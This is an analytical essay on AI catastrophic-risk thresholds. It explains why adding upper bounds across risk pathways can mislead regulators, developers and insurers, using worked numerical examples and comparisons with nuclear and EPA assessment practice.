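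The threshold and the estimate have to cover the same sources of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If society will accept 1% a year from all AI systems and five developers share that equally, each gets 0.2%. The developer in the example, with a mean of 0.39%, would pass a 1% threshold that applied to it alone, but it would use nearly twice its share of a threshold that covered all five.

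They also need to cover the same period and the same harms. A steady risk of 1% a year is about 4.9% over five years. Jackson and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If the developer's five pathways include only events with a million deaths, its total leaves out most of the risks that law covers.

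The result also depends on how much caution is already built into the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU code of practice requires a margin that allows for improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a regulator would tolerate 2% and sets the threshold at 1% to leave a margin. An assessor who compares the upper sum of 1.80% with that threshold allows for uncertainty twice, and rejects the model even though 1.80% is below the 2% the regulator would tolerate. The opposite mistake may be more common, since Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the margin.

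A regulator could also limit the probability that the risk is too high. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability with Bayesian networks. Under a 5% limit, the developer would pass if the uncertainties are independent (2.4%) and fail if they are linked (10%).

Two thresholds may work better than one when estimates are this uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues cite the rule for UK nuclear plants, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If an AI developer's range straddles a single threshold, the developer has to argue about which end to believe. A developer whose range falls in a middle band can skip that argument because it knows it has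 to keep reducing the risk.

### What a sum of bounds can prove

If every figure is a true upper bound, the list of pathways is complete, and the bounds add up to less than the threshold, then the risk is below the threshold and the assessor can stop there. This holds however exaggerated the bounds are and however the pathways depend on one another.

If the upper figures add up to more than the threshold, the risk itself may be above or below it. The upper figures in the table add up to 1.80%, and the mean total is 0.39%. Five other pathways, each with a mean of 0.30% and an upper figure of 0.36%, would have the same upper sum but a mean total of 1.5%. The upper sum alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, so the developer needs better estimates before anyone can say that it has breached the threshold.

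The conclusion that a risk is low enough depends on both conditions. IAEA guidance calls for a comprehensive list of hazards and operating states before an operator compares a plant's total with a safety goal, unless the goal covers only part of the risk or the operator can show that the missing parts don't threaten compliance. Few AI assessors could show the latter. The limits also have to be certain. If they are 95th percentiles, there could be as much as a 25% chance that at least one of the five is too low.

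Proving a breach requires lower limits on the risks from individual pathways. If several pathways don't overlap and their lower limits add up to more than 1%, the model has breached the threshold even if the list of pathways is incomplete, because finding more pathways can only raise the total.

When the upper sum is too high, the upper figures are a good guide to what the developer should investigate first, but a poor guide to what it should fix. In the example, the developer needs to cut the 1.80% sum by more than 0.80 percentage points to get below the threshold. Perfect knowledge of A might reduce its upper figure from 0.60% to 0.30%, leaving a sum of 1.50%. Tests showing that B and C are harmless would leave 0.90%. If B and C are independent, there is about an 86% chance that both are harmless, so the tests would probably succeed.

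### Two sums that recommend different safeguards

Suppose two safeguards cost the same and the developer can afford only one. One halves the risk from A, and the other removes B and C.

| Measure | Now | Halve A | Remove B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 0.39% | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| 95th percentile of total, independent | 0.87% | 0.67% | 0.63% |
| 95th percentile of total, fully linked (sum of upper figures) | 1.80% | 1.50% | 0.90% |

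Halving A cuts the mean by 0.15 percentage points, and removing B and C cuts it by 0.07. If 1,000 developers were in this position, halving A would prevent about 1.5 catastrophes a year, and removing B and C would prevent about 0.7. But halving A lowers the upper sum by only 0.30 points, while removing B and C lowers it by 0.90. A developer that judged safeguards by the upper sum would therefore choose to remove B and C, even though this would prevent fewer than half as many catastrophes as halving A.

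A regulator could make this worse by requiring the upper sum to be below 1%. The developer could comply by removing B and C, which would bring the sum to 0.90%, but not by halving A, which would leave it at 1.50%, so the rule would reward the less effective safeguard. If the uncertainties are independent, the real 95th percentile is nearly the same for both options, so most of the apparent advantage of removing B and C comes from assuming that all the risks are at their upper bounds at once.

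### Where summed bounds are useful

Summed bounds are most useful for screening, because a sum below the threshold makes a better estimate unnecessary. They can also be used to divide a risk budget among teams, as aircraft designers do. The developer could allow A 0.60% and each of the other four pathways 0.10%, for a total of 1%. The teams working on A and E already meet their limits, but those working on B, C and D would each have to lower their upper figure.

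The upper sum is also useful for decisions that nobody can reverse. Suppose B turns out to be real, with a risk of 0.50% a year. A developer that hosts its own model and withdraws it after a month has run a risk of about 0.04%. If it has published the weights and people use the model for three years, the risk is about 1.5%. Before publishing, a developer can use the upper sum to check whether the total would be acceptable even if every doubtful pathway were real. If the sum is below the threshold, the developer doesn't need to wait. If it is above, the developer has a reason to test B and C while the results can still change the decision.

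The same figures are misleading for other purposes. An insurer that based its premium on 1.80% instead of 0.39% would charge more than four and a half times the expected claims, before adding anything for capital. The sum would also mislead a developer weighing risks against benefits. Suppose the model would help researchers reduce the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by an average of 0.60 percentage points a year. The model would then prevent more catastrophes on average than it causes, but comparing its benefit with the upper sum would make it seem to cause three times as many as it prevents.

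Comparisons between developers are misleading if one estimates risk more cautiously than the other. Suppose the first developer publishes its upper sum of 1.80% and a second publishes a mean total of 0.80%. The second looks less than half as risky as the first, but it is about twice as risky, because the first developer's mean total is about half the second's. A regulator who acted on the published figures would also teach the first developer to estimate less cautiously next time.

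The EPA takes a more favourable view of cautious estimates in its online guidance on exposure assessment. It considers screening results suitable for setting priorities and comparing sites as well as for ruling out pathways. This is reasonable if assessors make the same cautious assumptions about every site, because the exaggeration is then similar everywhere and largely cancels out in a comparison. In the table, however, the exaggeration does not cancel out, because the upper figure is twice the mean for A and 20 times the mean for C.

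### The precautionary reply

Defenders of summed bounds can reply that an AI catastrophe differs from ordinary losses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. The paper concludes that assessments must be rigorous and specific to their context. Someone more cautious might conclude that developers should always act on the upper figures, because being wrong even once would be intolerable.

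All five pathways in the table lead to the same catastrophe, so making it a thousand times worse makes both safeguards a thousand times more valuable. Halving A still prevents about twice as much expected harm as the other safeguard. If the harm were infinite, any safeguard that reduced the risk at all would have infinite value, and there would be no reason to prefer one to another.

A catastrophe that severe is a good reason for a stricter threshold. Suppose the developer lowers its limit on the mean from 1% to 0.3%, so that the current total of 0.39% fails. Halving A would reduce the total to 0.24%, which is within the limit, but removing B and C would reduce it only to 0.32%. In this case, a stricter limit on the mean strengthens the argument for working on A.

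The precautionary reply is more convincing as an objection to the means themselves. Nobody has much evidence about B and C, and their combined mean of 0.07% could easily be too low. Removing B and C would be the better choice if their combined mean were above 0.15%, a little over twice the estimate. It would be if the chances that B and C are real were 22% and 11% instead of 10% and 5%, and few assessors could confidently rule that out. The choice would also change if the catastrophes caused by B and C were more than about twice as bad as those caused by A.

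Both are good arguments for raising the estimates for B and C, or for testing those pathways before choosing a safeguard, but neither justifies adding 95th percentiles. A developer that believes its means are too low should correct them and rank the safeguards again. If it adds 95th percentiles instead, it hides a judgement about two poorly understood pathways in a rule that also inflates the estimates for the other three.

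### Signs of a distorted total

A published report seldom contains enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation, but a reader can still spot some faults. One is a total that depends mostly on how finely the report divides the subject. This happens when every pathway has the same round upper bound, such as 0.1%, and the total is that bound multiplied by the number of pathways.

A report that calls its estimate "conservative" also deserves a closer look if it doesn't say which inputs are cautious and by how much. The Safety Directors Forum suggests running a best estimate alongside the cautious one, but the best estimate may itself be cautious. The Forum describes a nuclear operator whose worst-case radiation doses were about 200 times its best estimates. When the operator reviewed the best estimates, it found they already contained many cautious assumptions and were cautious enough on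 their own.

"Worst case" can also describe a figure that hides the worst result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for organising evidence under the EU code. The tool's worst-case option averages a model's lowest safety scores on each test item. If those scores are 95 out of 100 on nine items and 5 on the tenth, the "worst-case" result is 86, which looks good even though the model failed one item almost completely.

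Readers should also check whether the total depends on a weight that somebody chose. The same tool can combine a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, as

score = *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ

where the user sets *w* between 0 and 1. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 80 gets 90 if *w* is 0, about 42 if *w* is 0.5 and 20 if *w* is 1. Being able to change the weight is useful for exploring the evidence, but a report that prints one of these results without the weight has told its readers very little.

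An estimate much higher or lower than experience suggests is a warning sign. The Safety Directors Forum mentions an author who knew of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that they would not happen again, and estimated one fire in 10,000 years, which is 2,000 times lower than the recorded rate. At another site, engineers installed a radiation-triggered lock because they had overestimated the dose from nuclear fuel. When they brought in fuel to test the lock, the radiation was too weak to trigger it.

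Some developers use the same margin more than once. In the example, the mean total is 0.49% with the allowance for unlisted pathways, which leaves a margin of 0.51% below the threshold. The developer might dismiss a newly discovered pathway that adds 0.2% because it fits within the margin. It might then dismiss a safeguard that is weaker than expected and an upgrade that makes the model more capable for the same reason, though each adds another 0.2%. Each increase would fit within the margin on its own, but together they bring the total to 1.09%, which is above the 1% threshold.
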